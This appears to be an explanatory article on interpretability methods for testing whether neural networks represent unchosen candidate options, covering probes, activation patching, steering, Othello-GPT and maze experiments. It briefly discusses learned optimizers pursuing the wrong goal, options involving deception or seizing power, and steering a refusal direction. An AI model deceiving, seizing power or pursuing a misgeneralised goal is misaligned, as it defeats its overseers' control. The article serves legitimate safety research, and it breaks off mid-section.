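# How to tell whether a neural network represents distinct candidate options

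## Activations, internal search and the idea of a candidate option

Researchers sometimes describe neural networks that play chess, solve puzzles or write text as searching or planning on the way to an answer. This implies that the network not only gives good answers but also, at some stage of its computation, represents several possible actions or plans and picks among them. A candidate option is a possible action or plan that a network represents as available before it settles on one. An unchosen alternative is an option that the network does not take, whether or not the network ever represented it. Finding out whether a given network has candidate options is a task for mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how the computations inside trained networks produce behaviour.

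### What happens in a forward pass

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. The first layer takes numbers that describe the input, multiplies them by weights set during training, and adds the products. The results go to the next layer, and so on to the last. These intermediate results are called activations, and one run from input to output is called a forward pass. Because the weights stay the same across forward passes while the activations change with the input, anything the network computes about a particular situation has to appear in its activations.

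Most language models are transformers, a design that first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for instance, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026), which presents an interpretability tool for non-experts. Each token occupies one slot in the input sequence, its token position, and each position has its own activation vector at every layer. A component called attention lets a position read from itself and from earlier positions, never from later ones. A second component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Both add their results to the vector that is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update for layer ℓ in this form (leaving out a rescaling step):

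h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so information from an early layer can persist to a late one. The network could therefore represent a candidate option at any position and after any layer. Positions can correspond to things other than words; a chess network, for example, can have one for each square of the board. In a language model, a final step converts the last layer's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores are used to choose the output token.

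How does a vector of numbers hold information about corridors or rhymes? Single numbers in it often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers tend to look for feature directions instead. A feature direction is a direction in activation space whose strength tracks one property. If φ is the direction for "the word is French" and h is the activation vector, the product of the two, φ·h, measures roughly how strongly that property is present. On this picture the whole vector is approximately a weighted sum of such directions:

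h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. They also caution that a direction researchers have found may be only one of several ways the network encodes the same thing. A d-dimensional space has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for many more that overlap slightly. The hypothesis that networks use this extra room is called feature superposition. Researchers often separate the overlapping directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

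### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. For example, to find out if a network that moves through mazes encodes whether the way to the right is open, a researcher runs it on thousands of mazes, records the activations, labels each maze "open" or "closed", and trains the probe to predict the label from the activations. High accuracy on new mazes shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it.

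The logit lens, which needs no training, passes the activations at an intermediate layer directly through the model's output step. This shows what the network would answer if it stopped at that layer. When Lincroft and colleagues applied it to a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, "France" ranked first and "Paris" third for the layer 20 vector at the word "Tower".

Activation patching replaces part of a network's internal activity to see how the output changes, using three forward passes. In the *PatchLens* example, the model answers "Paris" to a source prompt about the Eiffel Tower and "Rome" to a target prompt about the Colosseum. The third pass repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation vector with the layer-20 vector from "Tower" in the Eiffel Tower run. The answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", so that vector carried enough information to switch the city. If the answer had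 stayed "Rome", the researcher would have tried other layers and positions.

Steering is also an intervention, but it uses a feature direction instead of a vector from another run. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction v to the activations h, giving h + αv, or subtracts it, and observes how the output changes. One way to get v is to average the activations over each of two sets of inputs and take the difference. In an example Barez and colleagues describe, v is the average over prompts that a chat model refuses minus the average over matched prompts that it answers, and steering with v strongly changes how often the model refuses.

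### Search needs something to search over

Later work on internal search most often starts from the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), a paper on AI safety. The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on some objective, and if the system itself explicitly represents that objective. Whether a system meets this definition depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching. A network qualifies if it runs a planning algorithm that predicts where various plans lead and picks one that leads somewhere desirable. A table that stores a separate answer for every input cannot qualify, because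 it does not search.

The definition requires an objective and a set of things for it to rank. Hubinger and colleagues devote much of their paper to the objective, particularly to how it might differ from the one the designers trained for, while the definition covers the set in a parenthesis. But an objective needs something to score, so a claim that a network searches is also a claim that it has candidate options in some form.

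*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that plays a box-pushing puzzle. It defines a search algorithm as one that generates multiple possible plans, complete or partial, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. Search therefore requires a set of candidates, but the paper defines a plan as just a sequence of future actions. A network could have a long plan that drives its behaviour without ever having represented an alternative.

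Not every search holds several candidate options at once. *Searching for Searching for Search*, an online essay, compares some familiar methods. One generates many options at random and discards the poor ones. Gradient descent, the method that trains most networks, holds a single option and keeps modifying it. Binary search starts with the entire space and discards half at every step, without listing the members. The items searched may not be actions, either. A maze-solver could search over chokepoints, or start from good outcomes and work backwards. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) gives the example of a chess player who looks for threats, since any successful plan has to deal with them. Someone who inspected that player's thinking for a set of alternative moves might find none and wrongly conclude that there was no search.

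A criterion can also be too broad. A thermostat follows a set rule, but a generous observer could describe it as searching over two options, "up" and "down". By that standard, every network with more than one possible output has candidate options, so saying that a network has them is uninformative. A useful criterion has to exclude the thermostat without requiring a network to search the way a textbook program does.

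A programmer can pause a hand-written chess engine and print its list of legal moves, each with a score next to it. In a trained network, nothing is labelled as a candidate. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the researcher's job to reverse-engineering a compiled program, with the network's parameters in place of the binary code. The researcher has to propose which activity represents which candidate, such as a pattern at one board square or a direction at one token position. The proposal can be wrong even when the network does represent candidates. NicholasKees and janus point out that an experiment with linear probes tests only for candidates in a format that linear probes can find.

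### A network at a junction

Imagine a network that steers a figure through a maze. The figure reaches a junction with an open corridor on each side, and the network outputs "left". At least three different computations could have produced that output.

The network may have represented both corridors as places it could go. Its activations would then contain separate representations of going left and going right, perhaps each with an estimate of the distance to the exit, and later layers would have favoured the left. Or it may have represented only the left corridor as a route. It might still have encoded the opening on the right, but as a state feature, a property of the current situation like the colour of the walls, rather than as an available action. Distinguishing an option from a state feature requires separate criteria. Or the network may have represented no routes and simply learned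 a rule that maps this junction to "left".

The output is "left" in all three cases, and watching more junctions of the same kind does not help tell them apart. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical input–output behaviour may carry out radically different computations. Hubinger made the same point about search in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, saying that one cannot tell from behaviour in training whether a model optimises internally or gets the same results with a collection of heuristics.

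Output scores alone don't show that a network considered an option. Suppose the network gives "left" 90% and "right" 10%. An output layer with a slot for each action produces a number for "right" whatever happened earlier in the network, even if the network only applied the stored rule. For the same reason, a runner-up in a logit-lens reading, like "Paris" at the word "Tower", is not enough to establish a candidate option.

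### Why it matters which network it is

The three networks may behave differently if the maze changes so that rubble blocks the left corridor. A network that represents both corridors and scores them again at each junction can switch to "right" without further training, if its scoring accounts for rubble. A network with the stored rule will walk into the rubble unless the rule also covers that case. A network that represents only the left corridor might detect the rubble but still have no other route to choose.

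Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model of why this kind of flexibility could pay. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each of which calls for an entirely different policy. Training can do a total amount P of optimisation, measured in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of remaining possibilities. Some of that, f(x), goes into building a network that can do x bits of its own searching when it meets a situation. The rest goes into tuning responses in advance, and training has to spread it over all N situations. Each situation then receives

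(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. As N grows, the share from advance tuning shrinks towards nothing, while the network can bring its own x bits to bear on whichever situation it faces. A varied environment thus favours networks that search. The authors call it a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and it leaves out a good deal that bears on real networks. NicholasKees and janus observe that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which caps how many steps of search fit into one forward pass. If the search needs the same subroutine at two depths, training has to build it twice. The argument makes it plausible that some networks hold alternatives, and no more than that; whether a particular one does is a matter for experiment.

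Representing alternatives would not make a network behave well, either. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger describes a model that is trained on small mazes with a green arrow at the end, then given larger mazes where the arrow is somewhere in the middle. The model may navigate well but head for the arrow instead of the end, because the two were in the same place during training. If its activations at a junction represented both the route to the end and the route to the arrow, and it took the second, a researcher would have evidence about what determined the choice. That evidence would be much harder to get from a network that represented only the route it took.

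*Searching for Searching for Search* questions whether looking for a complete search process inside a network is worth the effort, since such a process could take many forms and a good number of them involve no consistent objective. The options a network is considering seem a more manageable target. Identifying them would not be enough to establish the network's goal or predict its behaviour in new environments, but it could narrow down which search process is at work. It might also reveal options that involve deception or seizing power, which would be worth knowing about even when the network chose something else.

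## How a candidate differs from a feature of the current state

Suppose a chess network receives a position in which White's pawn on e4 attacks a black knight on d5. A researcher trains a probe to read "White can capture on d5" from the activations, and it is correct on almost every new position. The probe would do nearly as well if the network encoded only that White attacks d5, because a piece that attacks an enemy piece can usually capture it. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network represents the capture as a candidate option.

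A more accurate probe would not help. A trained network is normally deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations. *Conditional probing* (2021), a paper on measuring what probes find, builds this into its notation by writing a representation as φ(X), a fixed function of the input X. The rules of chess are a fixed function of the position too. The input therefore already settles which squares White attacks, which captures are legal and, given the network's weights, which move the network will play. In information theory, the information that activations h carry about a property Z is

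I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty left once h is known. If h is simply the raw board position, the remaining uncertainty is zero for all of these properties. By this measure a picture of the board contains every candidate move, before any network has processed it.

In *Before the Choice*, a framework for studying how language models represent possible futures, Sion (2026) accepts that hidden states hold no knowledge that was missing from the input. A researcher can hope to find how the network organises and uses the information in the input.

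### Five contents that a probe can confuse

A probe that seems to read "capture on d5" might be responding to a state feature (White's pawn attacks d5) or to an available action (the rules allow White to capture there). Usually both are present, but not always. If the white king stands on e1 and a black rook on e8, with only the pawn between them, the pawn still attacks d5 but may not capture there, because leaving the e-file would expose the king.

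The probe might also have found a forecast of the network's own output. Early layers can carry information about the move that the last layer will produce, so if the network is about to capture on d5, that information alone makes "capture on d5" readable. If the input is ambiguous, the network might encode rival readings of it, such as both "knight on d5" and "bishop on d5" for a blurred photograph of the board. The capture is a candidate option if, while the choice is still open, the network represents it as something it might do.

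Human choice involves a similar gap between what is available and what a person considers. Much of economics treats options as alternatives out in the world, so someone deciding where to take their partner for dinner has every restaurant in town as an option. *Options as mentalia* (2026), a philosophy conference abstract, objects that the person may not know all the restaurants. Some options, such as a picture that a painter is still imagining, are not out in the world at all. The abstract defines options as mental representations of courses of behaviour that agents take to be feasible for themselves. On this view, legal chess moves are like the restaurants. A position may have forty, and a network may represent all, a few or none of them as things it might do.

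### Board state and legal moves in Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment on state features in a game-playing transformer uses Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board and every move must trap and flip at least one of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on game transcripts in which each token names the tile where a player placed a disc. The transcripts included neither the board nor the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy.

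The researchers then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. At the best layer, a probe with one hidden layer misclassified 1.7% of tiles, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Training had therefore made the board much easier to decode from the network, but this did not show that the network used the board to predict moves.

To test that, Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activations until the probe reported a different state for one tile. They repeated the edit at each later layer so that the network could not recover the old board from unedited activations. They then compared the N legal moves on the board with that tile changed to the network's top N predictions, and counted every missing or wrongly included move as an error. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors per case, against 2.68 for the unedited predictions.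 For boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

The network thus computes legal moves from an internal representation of the board, and changing that representation changes the moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes this as two steps, in which the network first updates its board and then works out which moves are legal. Here, the features of the current state and the available actions are different contents.

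Those legal moves are not candidate options. Because the training games were random, the network learns to give every legal move the same probability, so its list of legal moves is the same thing as its forecast of the next token. Selecting a single move requires a sampling step outside the network. Sion adds that representing the current board is different from representing the boards that would follow from moves the network does not make.

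Li and colleagues also trained a version on championship games, where a legal but poor move should get a low probability. They edited tiles one at a time and measured how much each edit changed the probability of the top move. In the network trained on random games, almost no tiles mattered except those that made the move legal. In the championship network, many others mattered as well. That network's predictions depend on more than legality, which makes it a better place to look for candidates. The result doesn't show that it represents candidates, since a network could map board patterns directly to a strong move.

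### Two readings of one sentence

Ambiguous sentence openings are a clearer case of rivals that are active together. In "After the politician signed the bill", "the bill" may be what the politician signed, and a comma could come next. It may also begin a new clause, as in "After the politician signed the bill was…", where the comma after "signed" is missing. Linguists call these garden-path sentences because readers tend to follow the first reading until a later word rules it out.

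In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied such sentences, mainly in Pythia-70m, a small language model. They used sparse autoencoders to split the model's activations into features, then estimated how much each feature affected the difference between the probability of a comma or full stop and the probability of "was". Some influential features detected objects, which fits the first reading, and others detected subjects, which fits the second.

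On ambiguous sentences, both groups of features were active. Average activations ranged from 0.27 to 0.41, and on average more than half the features in each group were on. Those two proportions could not both exceed one half if the model had activated only one group on each sentence. A separate probe for grammatical relations also assigned some probability to each reading.

The features also affected the output. Hanna and Mueller turned subject detectors up and object detectors off at the last noun, and moved the end-of-clause signal back to the verb. The model's preference then switched from the comma to "was". Changing the same number of random features had no effect. However, the sets of features they found did not fully explain the mechanism. On a scale where 1 means that a set reproduces the full model's behaviour, the sets scored 3.48 for sentences like this one and 0.20 for another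 type.

Each reading is a claim about the sentence, such as "the bill is the object of 'signed'", whereas the model's possible actions are the tokens it can output. Each reading makes some tokens more likely, so a probe for whether the model might continue with "was" could succeed by detecting sentence structure. Hanna and Mueller also distinguish between representing an ambiguity and recognising it. Their model represents both readings, but they leave open whether any mechanism treats the two as mutually exclusive or decides between them.

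### Conditions for a candidate

The garden-path features have many of the properties we would want in candidates. They compete, the losing ones stay active, and all of them affect the output, but they lack the right content. The table lists the three conditions that best distinguish the five contents.

| Content | About the network's own action? | Present when the network does something else? | Counts in favour of that action? |
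|---|---|---|---|
| State feature | No | Yes | Only through further computation |
| Available action | Yes | Yes | No, it only admits the action |
| Rival reading | No | Yes | Only through further computation |
| Output forecast | Yes | No | Not necessarily |
| Candidate option | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Sion gives the content of a represented future the form "if action a occurs, state s may follow". Read strictly, this is too narrow a test for candidates, because it requires an outcome. Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions, with no outcome included. A network might represent "capture on d5" and "castle" with a strength for each, and choose the stronger without predicting where either leads. It seems reasonable to count those as candidates and to treat any attached outcome as a further finding. The if-then form is also not sufficient, because the action has to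 be one the network itself could take. If the network is playing White, "If Black takes on e4, White loses a pawn" has that form but describes a threat rather than a candidate.

A candidate must also be able to appear without being chosen, and much of the evidence for internal plans doesn't show this. Taufeeque and colleagues call a plan causally represented if it passes two tests. First, a simple model m must be able to read the plan from the network's current activations z. Given z and a hypothetical future state s, m(z, s) must give roughly the action the network will take in s. Second, changing z must change the network's later actions to match what m now reads. A plan that passes both tests helps cause the behaviour it predicts, but it is still only the plan the network follows. To look for alternatives, a researcher has to check m on cases where the network did something else.

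A network's representations of two candidates should also be able to vary separately. Suppose a network at a maze junction holds a single number, positive for left and negative for right. When the number is positive, a probe can decode left as the choice and, by elimination, right as the alternative, even though the network holds only one quantity. Sion ran into a version of this problem in experiments on unchosen paths. If the network represents both corridors as candidates, its representation of the right corridor should be able to change, for instance when that corridor gets longer, while its representation of the left corridor stays the same.

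Editing a network's activations is a hard way to test whether they represent a candidate or a feature of the current state. Harding illustrates the problem in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* with the sentence "The man with the children [MASK] at us". A model that fills the gap with "waves" may be using both the fact that "man" is singular and its analysis of the sentence structure. Both may be stored in the same activations, so an edit meant to remove one can damage the other. In chess, an edit meant to remove the option of capturing on d5 might also remove the information that White attacks d5. If the chosen move then changed, we could not tell which loss caused it.

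Harding proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property. They must carry information about it, the system must use that information in its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Activations can meet the first criterion much better than the second. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, a probe for the figure's own direction of movement had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 72.3 out of 100, but editing the activations along that probe produced the intended action only 7.1% of the time.

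To test for use, Harding would remove the information, leave everything else alone and see if performance drops. The difficulty is that nobody knows how the later layers read the activations. Harding therefore requires the edit to work against every probe g that is a plausible stand-in for those layers. If a(h) is the edited vector, then

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

has to hold for each such g, which means that every one of them becomes less certain.

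The test needs adapting for unchosen alternatives, because removing a losing option may leave the output unchanged even if the network compared it with the winner. Evidence that the network uses the option has to come from other changes, such as strengthening it or making the favourite worse. It also matters how the network uses the information. A network may use legality to exclude illegal moves, but that treats all legal moves alike. If a representation is of a candidate, strengthening it or raising its rating should make that action more likely to beat the others.

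Sion treats content, processing and guidance of choice as separate, each needing its own evidence. Content is information about a possible future, processing is building or updating that information, and guidance is its causal effect on the final action. A network could retrieve a stored prediction about the right-hand corridor, which would be content without any simulation of the route. It could also build a detailed representation that later layers don't use. Calling this unused representation a represented alternative seems harmless as long as nobody cites it as evidence of search, which requires the alternative to have had some chance of being chosen.

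Researchers disagree more about whether a candidate must be able to be wrong. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the example of smoke, which carries information about fire. But on the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a signal carries the information that something is so only if it is so, which means that information in this sense cannot be wrong. Harding adds the capacity to misrepresent as a criterion because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops this criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers it redundant for its purposes.

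Error is more useful as evidence that a network represents candidates than as a requirement for saying that it does. Suppose the pawn on e4 cannot legally capture because doing so would expose its king to check, but the activations mark the capture as available and the network's preference shifts towards it. A probe that only recovered the rules of chess could not explain this. The edited Othello boards provide similar evidence, because the activations represented a board that disagreed with the moves played, and the network's predictions followed the activations.

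### When two candidates are two

The number of candidates a network represents depends on whether we count first actions, whole sequences or outcomes. Suppose White's king is on g1, with pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Moving the h-pawn to h4 could begin an attack in which the pawn continues to h5 and challenges a black pawn on g6. The same move could be a precaution, because it leaves h2 free as an escape square for the king. A network that represents both plans has one candidate if we count first actions, and two if we count sequences or outcomes. By contrast, playing knight to f3 and then pawn to g3 reaches the same position as playing those moves in reverse order, provided the opponent replies in the same way. A network that represents both orders has two candidates if we count first actions or sequences, and one if we count outcomes.

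Decision theorists face this problem because their standard formula needs a list of options before it can rank them. The expected utility of an option A is

EU(A) = Σ P(Oᵢ | A) · U(Oᵢ)

where each possible outcome Oᵢ contributes its value U, weighted by its probability if A happens. The formula works for any proposition. As Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, points out, it gives a very high value to someone having discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago, but nobody can now choose that.

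The formula also suggests a reason not to identify options by their outcomes. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, imagines someone who finds a shrub and isn't sure if its berries are blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries. They are in fact blueberries. If the option is "eat a blueberry", the probability of poisoning given that option is about zero, so the calculation leaves out the risk. The option has to be "eat a berry from this shrub", which leaves open whether the berry is poisonous. Likewise, "win the knight on d5" is a poor description of a candidate if the network hasn't yet computed whether the capture wins the knight. A network that searches backwards from desirable outcomes would be an exception.

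Hedden narrows options further, to the decisions an agent can make now. Jane, a hiker, reaches a fast-flowing creek that she could in fact cross, though she seriously doubts it. If crossing counts as an option, the formula includes only cases where she gets across, not those where she tries and fails. But she can decide to cross whether or not she would succeed. On this account, a sequence of actions is not an option, because its later steps depend on later decisions. A present decision can still concern the future, so deciding on h4 as an attack and deciding on h4 as a precaution could be different options with the same first move.

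This fits some networks better than others. A network that carries its activations from move to move might already have settled on the attack, but one that starts afresh each time can settle only its current move, although it may still represent both plans as reasons for that move. Hedden and Schwarz also require that an agent be able to do whatever counts as its option. That requirement makes sense in a theory of what people ought to choose, but it suits the description of a network less well, because a network can rank an illegal move first. The championship version of Othello-GPT did so in 5.17% of cases.

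One view is that no fact about the network determines how finely to divide its options. Hedden allows that one can divide what an agent can do more finely or more coarsely and get a complete set of alternatives either way. Probing makes this easy because the researcher picks the labels. Labeling by first move will yield candidate moves and labeling by destination will yield candidate destinations, possibly from the same activations.

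The reply is that the network has its own way of dividing things up, which shows in what later computation does with the activations. Harding argues that a single activation vector carries information only relative to some way of decoding it, and the decoding that matters is the one the later layers perform. Suppose they rate the attack and the precaution separately, at v₁ and v₂, and give h4 the higher of the two:

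score(h4) = max(v₁, v₂)

An edit that lowers v₁ would then leave v₂ unchanged, and h4 would keep its score as long as the precaution was good enough. At that stage there are two candidates. If the later layers respond the same way to both plans, there is only one candidate, even if a probe can tell the plans apart. Schwarz's rule against redundant options excludes any option that a more specific option entails, so "play h4" does not count as a third.

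Othello-GPT gives this reply some support. Linear probes that classified tiles as black, white or empty never got below 20% error, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network did not store the board in a simple linear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player whose turn it was, and found that a linear probe could then read the board. These labels were closer to how the network represented the tiles than the ones the researchers had first chosen.

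This reply has limits. The count can change with depth: middle layers may represent the attack and the precaution separately, while the output layer has a single score for h4. A claim about how many candidates a network has therefore needs to specify the layer and the later step that treats them differently. Researchers also have to estimate how later layers decode the activations. They usually assume that simple or linear probes are good stand-ins, but Harding considers it an open question which probes qualify. Researchers also cannot count candidates by counting the features that a sparse autoencoder finds, because a larger dictionary may split one feature into several without any change in the network.

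## Tests of whether an unchosen alternative was represented

At the maze junction described earlier, both corridors are open and the network outputs "left". Researchers have four ways to test whether its activations also represented going right. They can decode the right-hand route from the activations, compare activations between two mazes that differ only in that route, suppress "left" and see what replaces it, or insert a representation of the right-hand route and see whether the network takes it. The first two give evidence about what the activations contain, and the last two about how those contents affect the choice. All four can give a convincing false positive when the network represented only the left corridor.

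### Decoding the right-hand route

The researcher takes mazes in which both corridors are open and the network goes left, and trains a probe to predict a fact about the right-hand route from the activations at the junction. The colour of the second room along that route, out of six possible colours, is a better label than whether the right corridor is open, which is only a state feature. If the probe predicts the colour correctly in new mazes much more often than one time in six, the activations contain information about where the unchosen route leads.

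However, if the activations contain a copy of the map, a powerful enough probe can learn to follow the corridor to the second room itself, so its success may reflect its own training. Researchers guard against this by using simple probes and comparing their scores with baselines. They can train the same probe on the raw map or on the activations of an untrained network. They can also shuffle the labels among the training mazes to measure how well the probe scores when there is no real relationship to learn. The relevant result is the probe's margin over the best baseline rather than over chance.

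The input may also contain a shortcut to the answer. Suppose every room has a number on its door, and the room at the end of the losing route always has the lowest number. A probe could then find that room by its number, without following the route. To check for this, a researcher can write a few simple rules that pick a room from the map without tracing routes, and measure how often they pick the right one.

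It is harder to spot when a probe infers the unchosen route by elimination. Suppose each maze has only two rooms at the second step, one red and one blue. If the chosen route passes through the red room, the unchosen route must pass through the blue one. A probe that reads only the network's representation of the chosen route can therefore identify the room on the other route every time. The researcher has to redesign the mazes, because collecting more of the same kind would give the same result whether or not the network represents the unchosen route.

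### Changing only the right-hand route

A matched pair of mazes can test whether a network represents the route it didn't choose. Both mazes have the same left corridor and a right corridor that leads to a red room and a blue room. In the first maze, the red room leads to an exit and the blue room is a dead end. In the second, the blue room leads to an exit and the red room is a dead end. The network goes left in both mazes, and the researcher checks whether the probe's reading of the right-hand route changes from red to blue.

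Suppose two mazes have the same chosen route and the same colours but different unchosen routes, and a probe is used to identify the unchosen route in each. A probe that uses only the chosen route, or only which colours are present, gives the same answer for both mazes, so it must be wrong for one. If the probe is right for both much more often than guessing would allow, the activations must differ in a way that tracks the unchosen route.

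Suppose a network chooses left at a junction in two mazes that differ only along the right-hand route, and its activations differ between them. This doesn't show that the network represents the right-hand route as an option, because a network that encoded only the map would show the same difference. A useful comparison is a third maze with a similar change in a place that no route from the junction reaches. If the activations respond just as strongly to that change, the original response may have nothing to do with routes. The output score for "left" should also stay the same across the original pair. If the change makes the right-hand route more attractive, "left" may lose some of its lead, and a probe could detect that shift in score instead of the route.

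### Suppressing "left"

To suppress the chosen option, the researcher finds a feature direction for going left and subtracts it at one layer while the network processes the original maze. Researchers have similarly suppressed a rhyme word that a language model had planned. If the output changes to "right", that does not by itself show that the network had already represented "right" as its second choice.

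Suppose a maze-solving network turns right after a researcher subtracts a "left" direction from its activations. At a junction with only two exits, this is weak evidence that the network represented "right", because lowering the score for "left" far enough makes "right" the highest-scoring option either way. The way the researcher builds the direction can also decide the result. If the direction is the average activation before left turns minus the average before right turns, subtracting it removes "left" and adds "right" at the same time. A better test uses junctions with several exits and a direction that contrasts left with all the others. The researcher uses a probe on the unedited run to predict which exit will replace left, then checks the prediction over many mazes.

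Even if the network outputs the predicted alternative after an edit, it may not have represented that alternative in the original run. When an edit removes one part of a network's computation, later layers sometimes compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. In the maze, the layers after the edit receive activations that don't clearly favor any route, and they may respond by computing a new one, which the network then outputs.

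Running the edit twice shows how much the later layers contribute to its effect. In one run, the later layers respond freely. In the other, the researcher fixes what they add at the values from the unedited run, so only the edit's direct effect reaches the output. Suppose the score for "right" is 1 in the unedited run, 1 with the later layers fixed, and 4 with them free. The later layers then produced the entire increase in response to the edit.

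If the network switches to "right" after the edit, later layers may have computed the right-hand route from the map, or they may have stopped suppressing a candidate that earlier layers already represented. To distinguish these, the researcher can also remove the earlier activity that seems to represent the right-hand route. If the network no longer switches, the replacement depended on something that was present before the edit. If it still switches, it probably recomputed the route or had a second copy. The extra removal must leave the map intact, because damage to the map could also prevent the switch.

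### Inserting a right-hand route

In an insertion test, the researcher takes activations that seem to represent a right-hand route in one maze and copies them into a run on another maze, where the network would normally go left. If the network now goes right, the copied activations are in a form that later layers can use, and they can influence the choice. Researchers have applied this kind of patching to alternative lines of play in a chess network.

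If the patch comes from a maze where the network went right, it may carry over a finished decision instead of a candidate. A better source is a maze where the network went left but the right-hand route was nearly as good, because the patch then transfers an option the network didn't choose. If that option is represented as a candidate, it should compete with the left-hand route in the new maze, so the network should go right when that route is long and left when it is short.

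Success would still not show that the original run on the second maze represented a right-hand route, because the researcher inserted that route. To link the result to the original run, the researcher has to show that the original run has activity of the same form at the same layer and position, and that strengthening this activity has the same effect.

An edited state can also lie outside the range that the network normally produces. A patch might combine an open right-hand corridor with activations from a maze where a wall blocks it. The later layers never met that combination in training, so their response may reveal nothing about how they handle real alternatives. Subtracting a large multiple of a feature direction carries the same risk. One way to check is to measure how unusual the edited vector h is:

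d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here μ is the average of ordinary activations at that layer, and Σ is their covariance, which records how much they vary in each direction and how those variations are related. This quantity, the Mahalanobis distance, is large when h differs from the average in directions where ordinary activations hardly vary. A small distance suggests, but doesn't guarantee, that the state is normal. Inserting patches of the same size that have nothing to do with routes also helps, as does watching what the network does next. If the network turns right and then follows the inserted route around several corners, that is much better evidence than a single changed move.

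### When averaging makes one option look like two

Neuroscientists have debated a similar question, whether a monkey's brain can plan two possible reaches at once. *Neural correlates of reaching decisions in dorsal premotor cortex* (Cisek and Kalaska, 2005) describes a task in which monkeys saw two possible targets before learning which one to reach for. Of the direction-sensitive cells involved in the task, 43% fired if either target lay near the cell's preferred direction. Taken together, the cells gave two simultaneous signals, one for each reach, and a later cue strengthened one and suppressed the other. Cisek and Kalaska recorded single neurons and averaged their activity over many trials. In *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018) recorded more than 100 neurons at once in each of two monkeys, which let them examine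 individual trials. Their averaged data also seemed to show two plans, but so did simulated data in which the monkey planned only one reach on each trial and usually favoured the same target. On single trials, only 6% of one monkey's planning activity and 3% of the other's passed a threshold for representing both targets, compared with 84% and 87% of activity simulated from models with two plans. Dekleva and colleagues acknowledge that their task was easier than those in earlier studies and may have led the monkeys to plan differently, so the experiment does not rule out that premotor cortex sometimes holds two plans.

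A researcher can record every activation in a forward pass and repeat the pass exactly, so there is no need to average away noise as there is with neurons. The problem returns when researchers report one score for a whole set of inputs. Suppose that, before settling on a move, a maze network represents only the left-hand route in half the mazes and only the right-hand route in the other half. Separate probes for the two routes will both beat chance, even though no run contains both. Let L and R stand for detecting the left-hand and right-hand routes in the same run. The separate rates guarantee only that

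P(L and R) ≥ P(L) + P(R) − 1

If each route appears in half of the runs, the two may never occur together. The researcher has to count how often both appear in the same run and compare that with the rate of false detections.

Sampling many outputs from a language model can mislead in the same way. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) took one response from GPT-3.5 and generated new continuations from each token and its likely alternatives. In one case, most continuations from before a particular token gave the correct answer, Robin Tunney, while nearly all those from after it gave Mia Sara. This method shows what the model could have written and where the outcome changes. Because the method does not examine activations, it cannot show that the model represented both answers during any one run.

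### Graphs with two correct paths

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for unchosen alternatives without training a probe to find them. They trained transformers the size of GPT-3 Small to find paths through graphs. The prompt lists each graph's connections in random order as pairs of numbered nodes, and the model must output a path from node 1 to node 2. Each graph has two correct paths, such as 1–9–5–2 and 1–3–7–2, which share only their first and last nodes. It also has decoy paths of the same length that start at node 1 but end at a different node. Short paths have four nodes and long ones have six. Extra branches make the correct paths harder to spot.

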